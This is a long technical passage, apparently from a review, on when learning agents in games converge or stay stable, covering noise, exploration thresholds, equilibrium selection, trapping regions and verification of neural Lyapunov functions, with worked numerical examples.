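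Suppose an agent has two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, and each round it observes this difference with noise of standard deviation 1. At γ = 0.1, the gap between the actions' scores after 100 rounds averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Under the entropic penalty, an agent with a gap of 10 plays the worse action only 0.005 per cent of the time.

The main risk is an unlucky run early on. Suppose the better action has a payoff only 0.2 higher, and the agents leave the region of attraction if the score gap ever falls 1 below its starting value. With normally distributed noise, the probability of this is at most exp(−0.4/γ), or 13.5 per cent at γ = 0.2 and 1.8 per cent at γ = 0.1.

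Constant steps also make convergence faster. If linear constraints define the available actions and the penalty is a sum of separate terms, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially with the entropic penalty. With the squared-distance penalty, the agents reach the corner itself after finitely many rounds. In the example with a payoff difference of 1, an agent with a step size of 1/t would need about 12,000 rounds, instead of 100 rounds with a constant step, to reach an average score gap of 10.

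The guarantee extends to agents that observe only their own payoffs. Such an agent slightly alters its action in each round and estimates the slope from the payoff it receives. The alterations must shrink over time, but not too quickly, because smaller alterations make the estimates noisier.

Without accumulated scores, the result can fail. Suppose an agent earns x on the range from 0 to 1 and simply moves its action by each noisy gradient, stopping at the ends of the range. If the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, it reverses the true gradient of 1 half the time, so the agent keeps leaving x = 1. (Lotidis and colleagues give this example with noise of ±1, which is too small to reverse the gradient.)

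### What happens without robustness

FTRL learners have no chance of converging to an equilibrium in the interior if the noise affects every direction, because the shocks to their scores do not shrink over time. At a corner that is not robust, the outcome can depend on the penalty. Lotidis and colleagues consider one agent that chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns −¾x^(4/3). Its best choice is x = 0, but the slope of the payoff is zero there, so the agent's incentive to lower x fades as x approaches 0.

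With the entropic penalty, this incentive fades exponentially as the agent's score y falls. The score then behaves like an ordinary random walk and keeps returning, so the agent converges with probability 0. With the penalty −2√x, the incentive fades only as |y|^(−2/3), which is slow enough that the score drifts away and eventually stops returning, so the agent converges with probability 1.

The example in Lotidis and colleagues' paper supports the claim that being at a corner does not guarantee convergence for every penalty. This is narrower than their conclusion that robustness is essentially necessary. They do not prove that every corner without robustness fails under some penalty, and in their example one penalty works perfectly.

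### Persistent noise favours pure strategies

Cauvin and colleagues study finite games in continuous time, where noise constantly disturbs the FTRL scores. In any game and at any noise level, every agent comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action within a finite time, and does so repeatedly.

Noise can push an agent towards a pure strategy even when its two actions are equally good. Under the entropic penalty, if the agent plays the first action with probability x, its log-odds z = ln(x/(1 − x)) equal the difference between the two actions' scores. Because the payoffs are equal, only noise changes this difference, so z is a random walk whose standard deviation grows without limit. When the standard deviation reaches 20, there is an 82 per cent chance that the agent is playing one of its actions more than 99 per cent of the time. The general theorem gives an upper bound on the waiting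 time to come within a distance ε of a pure strategy, but for the entropic penalty this bound grows exponentially in 1/ε², which makes it far too loose for practical use.

If the agents converge, they converge to a pure joint strategy, which Cauvin and colleagues show must be a Nash equilibrium. They therefore never converge in a game without a pure equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies. When the agents learn in rounds, the joint strategies that are stable with high probability are exactly the strict equilibria. Flokas and colleagues had already shown that, without noise, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). An agent's payoff differences do not depend on its own strategy, so the motion of the scores preserves volume, and a region of starting points cannot shrink to a joint strategy that uses every action.

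Noise also affects equilibria that rest on empty threats, which equilibrium refinements aim to exclude. In an entry game, a firm decides whether to enter a market while the incumbent threatens a costly price war. Without noise, about half of the starting points in Cauvin and colleagues' example lead to states that are not pure. With any amount of noise, the agents cannot converge to such states. While the other firm stays out, the incumbent earns the same whatever it plans to do, so noise makes its scores drift, and it may become accommodating enough to make entry profitable.

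Ritzberger and Weibull's condition for sets of actions still applies under noise. A set is stable exactly when it is closed under better replies. In Matching Pennies with a penalty of 2 for sitting out, agents that start close enough to using only heads and tails will very probably stop sitting out, though they never settle on heads or tails. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) states the same equivalence for agents that learn in rounds. Cauvin and colleagues report a gap in its proof of convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points.

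These results depend on where the noise enters. In an earlier model by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, noise acts directly on the strategies instead of the scores. For an agent that plays the first of two actions with probability x, this adds a drift of (s²/2)(2x − 1) to the log-odds, where s² is the variance the noise adds per unit of time. Near x = 1, the drift favours the action already in use by about s²/2, so if s² is above 2, the agent can get stuck on an action whose payoff is 1 lower than the alternative's. Noise in the scores does not produce this effect.

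In Matching Pennies, one can calculate how noise in the scores pushes the agents outwards. The distance V from half-half, which stays constant without noise or exploration, rises at an average rate of

(s²/2) [ x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) ]

if independent noise adds variance s² per unit of time to each agent's log-odds. This rate is positive unless both agents play pure strategies. This push causes the drift towards the edge in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. The agents do not become trapped there, because, as Cauvin and colleagues show, no smaller set of actions is stable in these games.

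### Why exploring agents can stay near a mixed strategy

Q-learners with a positive exploration rate T can stay near a 50-50 mix under the same noise because the effect of past shocks fades. When the two actions are equally good, the variance of an FTRL agent's log-odds is s²t after time t, whereas a Q-learner's settles at s²/(2T).

In Matching Pennies, as the strategies become more lopsided, the pull of exploration on V grows and the outward push from noise fades, so the pull outweighs the push near the edge. Cauvin and colleagues' theorem is therefore compatible with the stability of the mixed QRE, as the two results apply to agents with different memories.

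Weak exploration provides little protection, however. With s = 1 and T = 0.005, the log-odds of an agent with two equally good actions have a standard deviation of 10. About 65 per cent of the time, the agent plays one of the two actions with a probability above 99 per cent. Its QRE is still to play each action with probability one half, but it rarely plays close to that.

When agents explore, payoff errors also usually move the resting point, even near a strict equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 0.25, an error that reduces one agent's gain from defecting from 2 to 1.5 raises that agent's cooperation rate from about 0.03 to 0.25 per cent. Exploring agents therefore do not settle exactly at strict equilibria, but they can remain close to mixed ones.

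### Rare mistakes and very long waits

A game can have several strict equilibria. Each survives small payoff errors, but noise can still move the agents from one to another, as the escape-time calculations showed. In the early 1990s, Foster and Young examined where agents spend their time if mistakes are rare but never stop. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob then studied the same question, as did Young in a separate paper. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend there does not vanish as the probability of mistakes tends to zero.

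Ten agents play the version of the Stag Hunt in which hunting hare always pays 3. In each round, they choose the best reply to the share of stag hunters in the previous round, but each makes a mistake with a probability of 1 per cent. Stag is the best reply if more than three quarters of the agents hunted stag. Three mistakes in the same round are therefore enough to move the agents from stag to hare, but moving them back takes eight. On average, they leave stag after about 9,000 rounds and hare after about 2 × 10¹⁴. In the long run, they hunt hare almost all the time, although stag pays more when they all hunt it.

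In symmetric coordination games with two actions, this method generally selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent that plays both actions equally often. In this version, hare earns 3 against such an opponent and stag earns 2, so the equilibrium where both players choose hare is risk-dominant.

With 100 agents, leaving stag takes 26 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds. At a million rounds per second, that is tens of thousands of times the age of the universe. The prediction that such a population will end up hunting hare is correct, but if it starts with stag, no observer should expect to see the switch.

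In log-linear learning, agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. One randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action by the Boltzmann rule, with temperature τ in place of T, taking the others' current actions as given. Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, recall the standard result that, in potential games, the joint actions with the highest potential are stochastically stable. (Potential here rises with the agents' payoffs.) In the original two-agent Stag Hunt, the potential is 4 at mutual stag, 3 at mutual hare and 0 otherwise. The share of time spent at each joint action is proportional to exp(potential/τ).

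| Temperature τ | Share of time at mutual stag | Average wait to move from mutual hare to mutual stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | about 800 rounds |
| 0.25 | 98% | about 330,000 rounds |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | about 2 × 10¹³ rounds |

Lowering the temperature makes the prediction sharper, but agents then take much longer to approach the predicted equilibrium. This trade-off remains even when the equilibrium is unique. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), agents apply the Boltzmann rule to a small random sample of others' actions. With a sample of one, every population game has a single, stable equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt at low temperature η, nearly everyone hunts stag in this equilibrium. But an agent that has just observed a hare hunter chooses stag with a probability of only about exp(−3/η), so at η = 0.25 a population that starts out hunting hare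 needs on the order of 160,000 units of time to get close to the equilibrium.

### Which mistakes the agents make

Collins and colleagues extend the result for potential games to two-action games whose payoffs depend on past play. If these payoffs always favour an action at least as strongly as a fixed potential game does, and the fixed game's potential is highest only when everyone chooses that action, then everyone choosing it is stochastically stable. They apply the theorem to an epidemic in which infections make masks more attractive and masks reduce infections. Their condition for universal mask-wearing uses the share of people who are susceptible where the argument needs the share infected, so it can hold even when masks are not attractive enough. The general theorem does not depend on this example.

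Even when all payoffs are positive, rare mistakes do not guarantee that learning agents will spend most of their time near an equilibrium. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) studies agents that increase the probability of the action they just played in proportion to its payoff. Because payoffs are positive, even a poor action becomes more likely after it is played. Without mistakes, the agents eventually repeat one joint action forever, whether or not it is an equilibrium. With rare mistakes and a constant step size, they spend almost all their time near pure joint strategies, and the paper gives a method for calculating which ones.

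The agents' attitude to risk can also change which equilibrium is selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) identifies a threshold for this attitude in a class of two-action games. The equilibrium with the higher payoff is stochastically stable on one side of the threshold, and the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case is stochastically stable on the other. In the Stag Hunt where hare always yields 3, these are the stag and hare equilibria respectively.

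Exploration can also play the role of mistakes. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) considers agents that act on beliefs about each other and occasionally explore. Making exploration rare enough brings the share of time they spend in stochastically stable states as close to 100% as desired. In these states, they play approximate Nash equilibria.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows that, in games with a changing environment, the exploration rule influences which equilibrium the agents select. If all agents follow the same rule and explore less when they earn more, learning favours the equilibrium at which the worst-off agent earns the most. In the Stag Hunt where hare always yields 3, such a rule would favour stag, whereas equally likely mistakes favoured hare. The prediction again applies when exploration is very rare,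 so the agents may take a long time to reach the favoured equilibrium.

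## How can a system be designed for stability, and what does it cost?

When agents rarely explore, a game can have several equilibria, and the learning rule influences which one they reach. A designer can remove this uncertainty by making the agents explore more, because with enough exploration every game has a single equilibrium.

### How much exploration is enough

Hussain and colleagues gave a general answer in 2023. They use the influence bound δ, which is the largest change in the payoff of any action that one other agent can cause by switching its own action. In a game with N agents, Q-learners converge to a unique QRE if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

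T > δ(N − 1).

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag has a payoff of 4 or 0 depending on the other agent's choice, so δ is 4 and the threshold for two agents is T = 4.

The proof uses monotone games. Take any two joint strategies x and y, and let rₖ(x) list the payoffs of agent k's actions when the others play according to x. The game is monotone if

Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ) · [rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)] ≤ 0.

Each term in this sum is an action's change in probability multiplied by its change in payoff. In a monotone game, actions do not, on balance, pay more when agents play them more often. The Stag Hunt is not monotone, because stag pays more when both agents hunt it more often.

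Exploration changes this by adding −T ln x to the payoff of an action with probability x, so an action becomes less attractive as an agent uses it more. If T exceeds δ(N − 1), this effect outweighs any effect the other agents can have on the payoffs, and the sum is negative for any two different joint strategies. At a QRE, all of an agent's actions have the same adjusted payoff, so the sum would be zero for two different QREs. There can therefore be only one QRE.

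The same inequality implies convergence. If p is the QRE, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the current strategies x changes at a rate equal to the sum for x and p, computed with the adjusted payoffs. The divergence therefore falls until the agents reach p.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Solving the Stag Hunt equations shows that only one resting point remains once T exceeds about 1.16, well below 4. Part of this gap comes from the proof's bound on how much one agent can affect other agents' payoffs. When an agent moves probability from one action to another, the bound includes both the loss and the gain. Counting the move once halves the threshold to δ(N − 1)/2 for agents with the same exploration rate. This lower threshold is exact for two agents that choose between two actions and each earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. They have one resting point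 above T = 0.5 and three below it.

*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) estimates the critical exploration rate for typical games instead of the worst case, by analysing games with random payoffs in the limit of very many actions. The critical rate increases with the number of agents and with how closely their payoffs align. For many agents with identical payoffs, it is roughly twice the rate for zero-sum games with the same number of agents.

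When exploration is below the critical rate, the agents settle on one of several resting points if their payoffs are aligned, but behave chaotically if their payoffs are opposed. Exploration above that rate therefore makes the outcome independent of the starting point in coordination games, and allows the agents to settle in these competitive games.

### Why the number of neighbours matters

The general threshold grows with the number of agents, but in many systems each agent interacts with only a few others. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues replaced N − 1 in the threshold with the agent's number of neighbours, for games in which agents on a network play a separate two-agent game with each neighbour. The table applies their condition to 20 agents with an influence bound of 1. The last column shows how the required exploration affects an agent that earns 4 more from one of its two actions,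 whatever its neighbours do.

| Position in the network | Neighbours | Exploration threshold | Share of time on the action that pays 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent in a full network | 19 | 19 | 55% |
| Centre of a star | 19 | 19 | 55% |
| Outer agent of a star | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Any agent in a ring | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Agents in the full network explore so much that they almost ignore an advantage of 4, while agents in the ring mostly exploit it. Adding agents to the ring does not raise the threshold.

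The threshold also depends on the size of the payoffs. If each agent in the full network received the average of its 19 payoffs instead of their sum, the influence bound would be 1/19 and the threshold would fall to 1. But averaging would also shrink the agent's incentive to respond to any one neighbour.

Hussain and colleagues give a further condition that accounts for competition by replacing δ with σ/2, where σ measures how far the payoffs of two neighbours are from cancelling out. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough. In simulations with three-action games, the lowest exploration rate at which the agents settled grew linearly with the number of agents in full networks but stayed constant in rings. This minimum rate was also lower in a nearly zero-sum game.

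Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for random competitive games. Their estimate of where learning becomes unstable depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. In one simulation of 50 agents playing a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, learning settled at an exploration rate of about 0.3 when the agents were connected in a ring, but required a much higher rate when every agent was connected to every other. Their theory is exact only for infinitely many actions, and they note that slow convergence can look like a failure to converge in a simulation of limited length.

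### Which agents have to explore

Leonardos and colleagues proved that learning in zero-sum networks converges exponentially fast if every agent explores. The divergence from the QRE decays at a rate at least equal to the lowest exploration rate, so if that rate is T = 0.1, the divergence halves within about seven units of time.

A system can sometimes be stable when only some of its agents explore. If only the second agent in Matching Pennies explores, the eigenvalues near half-half have real part −T/2, so deviations fade half as fast as when both explore. Leonardos and colleagues also simulated an asymmetric version of the game in which one exploring agent was enough.

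In a larger game, having only some agents explore did not produce a unique outcome. Seven agents stood in a line between two additional agents with fixed actions, and each of the seven earned points for matching the next agent and for mismatching the previous one. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria because some agents are indifferent between their actions. When only the first three agents explored, the fourth and sixth ended up with different strategies in different runs. When all seven explored, every run led to the same QRE. A designer who controls only part of a system may therefore be unable to make its outcome unique.

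In 2023, Hussain and colleagues listed games with a concave potential among those in which any positive exploration rate is enough. Almost no finite games belong to this class, because their potential can be concave only if no agent affects another's incentives. This follows for the same reason that mixed equilibria are weak in potential games. Ordinary coordination games such as the Stag Hunt are therefore excluded.

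### What exploration costs

An exploring agent keeps playing actions that it knows to be worse. Hussain and colleagues calculated how much it could gain at a QRE by switching alone to its best action. For an agent with strategy x, the gain is

T [ maxᵢ ln xᵢ − Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ ].

If an agent at a QRE plays two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first action pays T ln 9, or about 2.2T, more than the second. The agent plays the worse action a tenth of the time, so it could gain about 0.22T by always playing the better one. This gain is never more than 0.28T with two actions, and is at most about 1.1T with ten. A QRE is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error equal to the largest such gain among the agents.

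This error does not measure how well the agents do together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 5, each agent could earn about 0.67 more by always defecting. Yet each earns 2.18 on average, more than the 2 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium, because exploration makes them cooperate more often.

In the Stag Hunt, where exploration lowers payoffs, a loose threshold greatly increases the loss. At T = 4, the value in the general theorem, the agents hunt stag about 56 per cent of the time and earn 1.8 each. At T = 1.16, they hunt stag 96 per cent of the time and earn 3.7. But at the lower rate, agents that start at hare move very slowly past the point where the other resting points have just disappeared.

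Hussain and colleagues propose a way to reduce exploration without knowing the exact threshold. A central controller starts with exploration rates that satisfy the theorem and repeatedly lowers the rate of the agent with the largest possible gain from switching. It stops when the agents no longer settle and keeps the last QRE they reached. They report that, in 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, the method brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium.

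The final exploration rates, however, may be close to the stability boundary. Small deviations can then fade slowly, which means that the return rate r is low and the bound D/r on the effect of a lasting disturbance is large. The controller also tests for convergence using observed strategies, which does not show that agents would reach the same QRE from other starting points. A designer who expects disturbances should therefore stop lowering the rates sooner.

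### When agents earn more by not settling

Stability can also deprive the agents of the extra payoff they would earn by cycling. In 2023 experiments, Hussain and colleagues studied three agents in a circle, each of which earns a payoff when its action differs from the previous agent's. In the simplest version, this payoff is 1. If all three agents choose the same action, they earn nothing; otherwise, exactly two of them earn 1.

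At the half-half equilibrium, all three agents agree a quarter of the time, so their total payoff averages 1.5. Cycling agents can earn a total of nearly 2 if they rarely all agree. Once the exploration rate T exceeds 0.25, small deviations from half-half die out, and agents that settle there lose the extra payoff. In the experiments, raising T made the cycling agents converge but reduced their total payoff. In further tests on random games with five and seven agents, the total payoff also fell on average as T rose, though not in every game.

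Hussain and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem about games made up of two-agent interactions. Suppose the agents' regret per round vanishes and their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even though their current strategies never settle. Then their long-run total payoff is at least as high as at the equilibrium. The proof compares each agent's earnings with what it would have earned by always playing its own average strategy.

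The two totals can be equal under the theorem, and in monotone games they always are. In games made up of two-agent interactions, the difference between the current total and the equilibrium total has two parts. One is proportional to the agents' deviations, which average to zero. The other is the sum that defines monotone games, and that sum is never positive. Cycling agents therefore can't earn more than the equilibrium total, although Hussain and colleagues describe monotone games as a case in which they do.

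Agents in zero-sum networks therefore need little exploration to converge, and they lose no lasting gains by converging instead of cycling. The conflict between stability and payoffs arises in non-monotone games, where a designer may also need much more exploration. In those games, cycling may be preferable if only the long-run total payoff matters, but it is a poor choice if someone has to predict the agents' behaviour or if any part of the cycle is unacceptable.

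### Equilibria that move in proportion to payoff errors

Designers often have to work with estimated payoffs. If two actions have payoffs of 1.01 and 1, an agent without exploration always plays the first, but an estimation error slightly above 0.01 is enough to make it switch completely to the second. If the two payoffs were swapped, an agent with T = 0.5 would only lower its probability of playing the first action from about 50.5 per cent to about 49.5 per cent.

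Enough exploration has the same effect on whole equilibria. If T exceeds the network threshold based on σ by a margin α, the proof of that threshold implies that a payoff error of total size ε moves the QRE by at most ε/α. Too little exploration gives no such guarantee, because a small error can make one of several resting points disappear.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* combines exploration with risk aversion. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the possibility that the others will act in ways that hurt it. In one standard form, it values an action with uncertain payoff u at

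−(1/κ) ln E[exp(−κu)],

where E is the average over the other agents' actions and a higher κ means more caution. The resulting resting point is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. The paper proves that the corresponding policies change at most in proportion to errors in the estimated payoffs, and gives an example in which a Nash equilibrium lacks this property.

Stability here refers to how the equilibrium the algorithm computes depends on its payoff estimates. This is useful because the algorithm repeatedly solves for an equilibrium while those estimates are still inaccurate. In experiments on coordination tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as other agents with partners they had trained alongside. With unfamiliar partners, they were substantially more robust than agents trained with Nash-based methods.

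Caution can also lead agents away from the outcome with the highest payoff. In the Stag Hunt where hare always yields 3, a risk-neutral agent prefers stag if its partner hunts stag more than 75 per cent of the time, but an agent with κ = 1 prefers it only if the partner does so more than about 97 per cent of the time.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a regularised equilibrium to balance several objectives for a language model without retraining it. Each objective is a player with a reward for each candidate token (a piece of text the model could produce next), and it offers the model an incentive of at most that reward. The model favours tokens with high total incentives, but a penalty of strength τ discourages it from departing from its original probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting token probabilities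 are unique.

They also analyse how small errors in the rewards or the original probabilities affect the equilibrium, but their theorem requires a very large τ. With ten candidate tokens and two objectives, τ must be at least 14,400 times R, where R is at least as large as any difference between a reward and the incentive offered. An objective benefits from offering more for a token only if the token's difference exceeds the objective's average difference by more than τ. That never happens under the theorem's condition, so the theorem proves stability only for the case where no objective offers anything and the model keeps its original probabilities.

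Smaller values of τ can still give smooth behaviour. Suppose τ is 1 and a single objective assigns a reward of 3 to one of two equally likely tokens and 0 to the other. At equilibrium, the model chooses the rewarded token 60.9 per cent of the time. Raising the reward to 3.1 increases this to 61.8 per cent. If the reward is below 2, the objective offers nothing.

### Learning rules that look ahead

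Exploration usually moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium. To make agents settle at the Nash equilibrium, a designer can change how they respond to each other. Leonardos and colleagues mention several methods of doing this in competitive games, including the extra-gradient method, in which agents take a trial step before each real one.

In Matching Pennies without exploration, ordinary learning in rounds makes the agents spiral away from half-half. With the extra-gradient method, both agents take a trial step of size a and look at the payoffs there. They then return to where they were and take a real step of the same size in the direction that those payoffs favour. Near half-half, with deviations u and v, this gives

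u(next) = (1 − a²) u + a v

v(next) = (1 − a²) v − a u

Each step multiplies the distance from half-half by √(1 − a² + a⁴), which is below 1 for any step size a between 0 and 1. At a = 0.1, deviations shrink by about 0.5 per cent per step, whereas ordinary learning makes them grow by the same percentage. The exact Nash equilibrium is now stable, at least for small deviations.

The method requires two payoff evaluations per step, and both agents have to use it. If only the first agent responds to the second agent's trial step, neighbouring paths spiral neither in nor out, and the agents keep cycling. Small steps also make recovery slow. At a = 0.01, a deviation takes about 14,000 steps to halve.

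Looking ahead does not stabilise every equilibrium, and it can make agents leave one faster. If both agents deviate in the same direction from the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, an ordinary step with a = 0.1 multiplies the deviation by about 1.17, while an extra-gradient step, which looks ahead, multiplies it by about 1.20. A designer therefore has to know the type of game before choosing the rule, which agrees with Toonsi and Shamma's finding that no single rule stabilises the mixed equilibria of all games.

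### A fixed structure around a learned component

If the aim is to keep the environment's state within limits, the agents' strategies may not have to settle. A designer can restrict the learned component so that every decision it can make is safe, and the learned policy itself then needs no certificate.

A traffic light, for example, might serve two roads in a 60-second cycle. Changing the lights takes 10 seconds, which leaves 50 seconds of green. One car can pass every 2 seconds during green. A fixed rule gives each road at least 20 seconds of green per cycle, and a learned controller can divide the remaining 10 seconds between them in any way.

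Suppose nine cars arrive on each road per cycle and the fixed rule alone lets ten through. A long queue then shrinks by at least one car per cycle, even if the controller is badly trained, still learning or faulty. The closed-loop queue dynamics are stable, although the controller's strategy may cycle or keep changing indefinitely.

The guarantee depends on the amount of traffic. If 11 cars arrive each cycle on one road, a controller that always gives the spare seconds to the other road lets the first road's queue grow by one car per minute.

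The fixed rule can also cause queues that a free controller could avoid. Suppose three cars arrive per cycle on one road and 17 on the other. The roads need 6 and 34 seconds of green, which fits within the available 50. But the rule reserves 20 seconds for the quiet road, so the busy road gets at most 30 seconds and its queue grows by two cars per minute, however good the controller is.

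## How can stability be checked when the agents are neural networks?

The fixed rule in the traffic example guaranteed each road 20 seconds of green, whatever the controller learned. Without such a rule, someone has to check whether the learned behaviour stays within the limit. This is hard with neural networks because a policy can have thousands of adjustable numbers (weights) and nobody can solve its equations by hand.

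The strongest evidence is a proof that learning cannot take the agents outside an acceptable set of strategies. The next strongest is a neural-network Lyapunov function that a program has verified, usually for fixed policies. If neither is available, one can record training runs and measure how the agents move.

### Proving that learners stay inside a region

Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, give an algorithm for proving that a set of joint strategies is a trapping region, which the agents cannot leave. The agents don't have to converge. One round of learning is

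x(next) = x + γF(x)

where x lists the adjustable numbers of all agents, F(x) is the push that their learning rules give to these numbers, and γ is the step size. A set is a trapping region if a step from any of its points ends in its interior. If the set is also convex, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it contains a resting point of the learning rule.

Checking every point of the set would take too long. If the steps are small enough, however, agents can only get out by crossing the boundary. Czechowski and Oliehoek use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each number, and check that F points inwards on every face. For each face, the algorithm works as follows:

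1. It computes the push at the centre of the face. If the push is zero or points outwards, the box is not a trapping region.
2. Otherwise, it computes how much the push could change between the centre and the corners. This requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast F changes with distance. If the push would still point inwards after the largest possible change, the whole face is safe.
3. If the result is unclear, it cuts the face in half along its longest side and repeats the test on both halves.

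Suppose we want two Q-learners in Matching Pennies, both with exploration rate T = 1, to keep their probabilities of playing heads, x and y, between 0.2 and 0.8. On the face x = 0.8, x moves inwards wherever 2(2y − 1) − ln 4 is negative. At the centre of the face, y = 0.5, this expression is −1.39. Suppose we know only that it changes by at most 5 per unit of y. It could then rise by 1.5 between the centre and either end of the face, which would make it positive, so the test is inconclusive. If we split the face in half, the values at the centres of the two halves, y = 0.35 and y = 0.65, are −1.99 and −0.79. The expression can rise by at most 0.75 from the centre of each half, so it is negative on the whole face. The other three faces give the same result by symmetry.

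The earlier guarantee for the 80 per cent mark held against any opponent but required T to be at least 1.45. The box requires only T above 0.87 because it also limits how far the opponent can go, but its guarantee holds only if both agents follow the learning rule.

The agents also stay in the box if errors change the payoff difference between an agent's actions by less than the weakest inward push, which at T = 1 is ln 4 − 1.2, or about 0.19. This holds even if the errors vary from round to round.

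### What the method needs, and what it costs

The proof requires the exact learning rule, a Lipschitz constant and a small step size. Czechowski and Oliehoek limit the step size to the weakest push on any face divided by the product of the Lipschitz constant and the strongest push inside the box.

In one example, two agents adjust the numbers ψ and θ to reduce the losses ψ⁴ + εψθ and θ⁴ − εψθ. The only resting point is (0, 0), but agents that start very close to it move away and end up in a cycle. The square where both numbers are between −√ε and √ε is still a trapping region for small steps. For example, on the face ψ = √ε, the push on ψ is −4ε^(3/2) − εθ, which is never above −3ε^(3/2), so it points into the square.

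The agents in this example only narrowly fail to converge. In continuous time their squared distance from (0, 0) always falls, and only the finite steps keep them from settling. With ε = 0.03 and a step size of 0.001, they circle at a distance of about 0.0004, while the verified square reaches from −0.1 to 0.1. Czechowski and Oliehoek write that no Lyapunov function exists here, which is true for exact convergence. But the squared distance still falls everywhere outside a tiny disc around (0, 0), and this bounds the agents much more tightly than the square does.

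They also report that the same square passes at ε = 0.04, with a step-size limit of 10⁻¹⁷. But at ε = 0.04 the push across a face is exactly zero at a corner, so the square is not a trapping region under their definition. The tiny limit is probably a rounding error, which a rigorous program would have to rule out.

Their most practical example is a simulated network of four intersections. Each intersection learns how to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions, and the box requires at least 20 seconds for each. Since the simulator provides no formula for F, they tested 125 points on each of the box's eight faces, and the push pointed inwards at every point. The test took about half an hour on 32 processors, whereas 500 steps of a single learning run took about eight hours.

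Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude that the learners can never leave the box. Their theorem supports this only if the push cannot reverse direction between the tested points, and they give no Lipschitz constant for the simulator. The points are 5 seconds apart in each direction, so parts of a face are more than 4 seconds from the nearest one. The test is good evidence that the learners stay in the box, but it does not prove it.

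The cost rises steeply with the number of adjustable numbers. A box in N dimensions has 2N faces, each with N − 1 dimensions. With five test points per direction, that makes 1,000 points for N = 4 and about 39 million for N = 10. The rigorous algorithm has the same problem, because halving a face in every direction multiplies the number of pieces by 2^(N−1). (The running-time formula in the paper understates this, as it counts halvings instead of pieces.)

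The method therefore cannot handle a whole neural network. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest applying it to agents that retrain only the last layer of a large network, or using symmetries between identical agents. Even a last layer would have to be very small.

### Training and verifying a Lyapunov function

Once the policies are fixed, the remaining question is whether the environment's state returns to its target. A Lyapunov function V, which falls along every path, would prove that it does, but it is rarely possible to write one down for neural network policies. Researchers therefore train another neural network to serve as V. For a system that moves in steps, V has to fall by at least a fixed share each time:

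V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(state)

for some κ between 0 and 1.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can check this for every state in a box. The program first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it computes guaranteed limits by enclosing each curved part of the calculation between straight lines. For example, x² lies between the lines x − 1/4 and x when x is between 0 and 1. From 0 to 1/2, the lines x/2 − 1/16 and x/2 enclose it, so halving the interval shrinks the gap from 1/4 to 1/16. The program therefore keeps splitting the box until the limits are tight enough, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which does not mean the system is unstable.

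The condition usually fails somewhere in a large box, so the program checks it only where V is below some level ρ. It also checks that the next state stays in the box. If both checks pass, the states with V below ρ are part of the target's region of attraction.

Li and colleagues extend the method to lasting disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most v to V in each step, and v/κ is no larger than ρ, the state cannot leave the verified region. The ratio v/κ plays the same role here as D/r did for learning agents. For instance, with κ = 0.1 and v = 0.02, V eventually falls to about 0.2 or less.

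Training on the violations that the verifier finds can improve V. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this for vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They first train V and the policies together on 30,000 recorded pairs of states to reduce violations. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it and 20 slightly altered copies to the data, then train again. The process took two rounds of training for the vehicles, three for the drones and six for the power grid.

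In all three cases, the verifier found violations after the initial training. A function that satisfies the condition on every sampled state is only a candidate until it is verified. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of an earlier method for networks, because that method's neural Lyapunov functions need a separate check before they prove stability.

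Formal checks are slow even for small networks. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a specialised verifier that took 1,519 seconds to verify a Lyapunov function with 80 neurons. The general program alpha-beta-CROWN neither proved nor disproved any of the required properties of that function within two hours. For a function with 50 neurons, it still had one piece left to resolve after 136 million splits. Difficulty also depends on factors other than the number of neurons. Zhou and colleagues verified functions with hidden layers of 64 neurons for their own systems.

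### From single agents to a network

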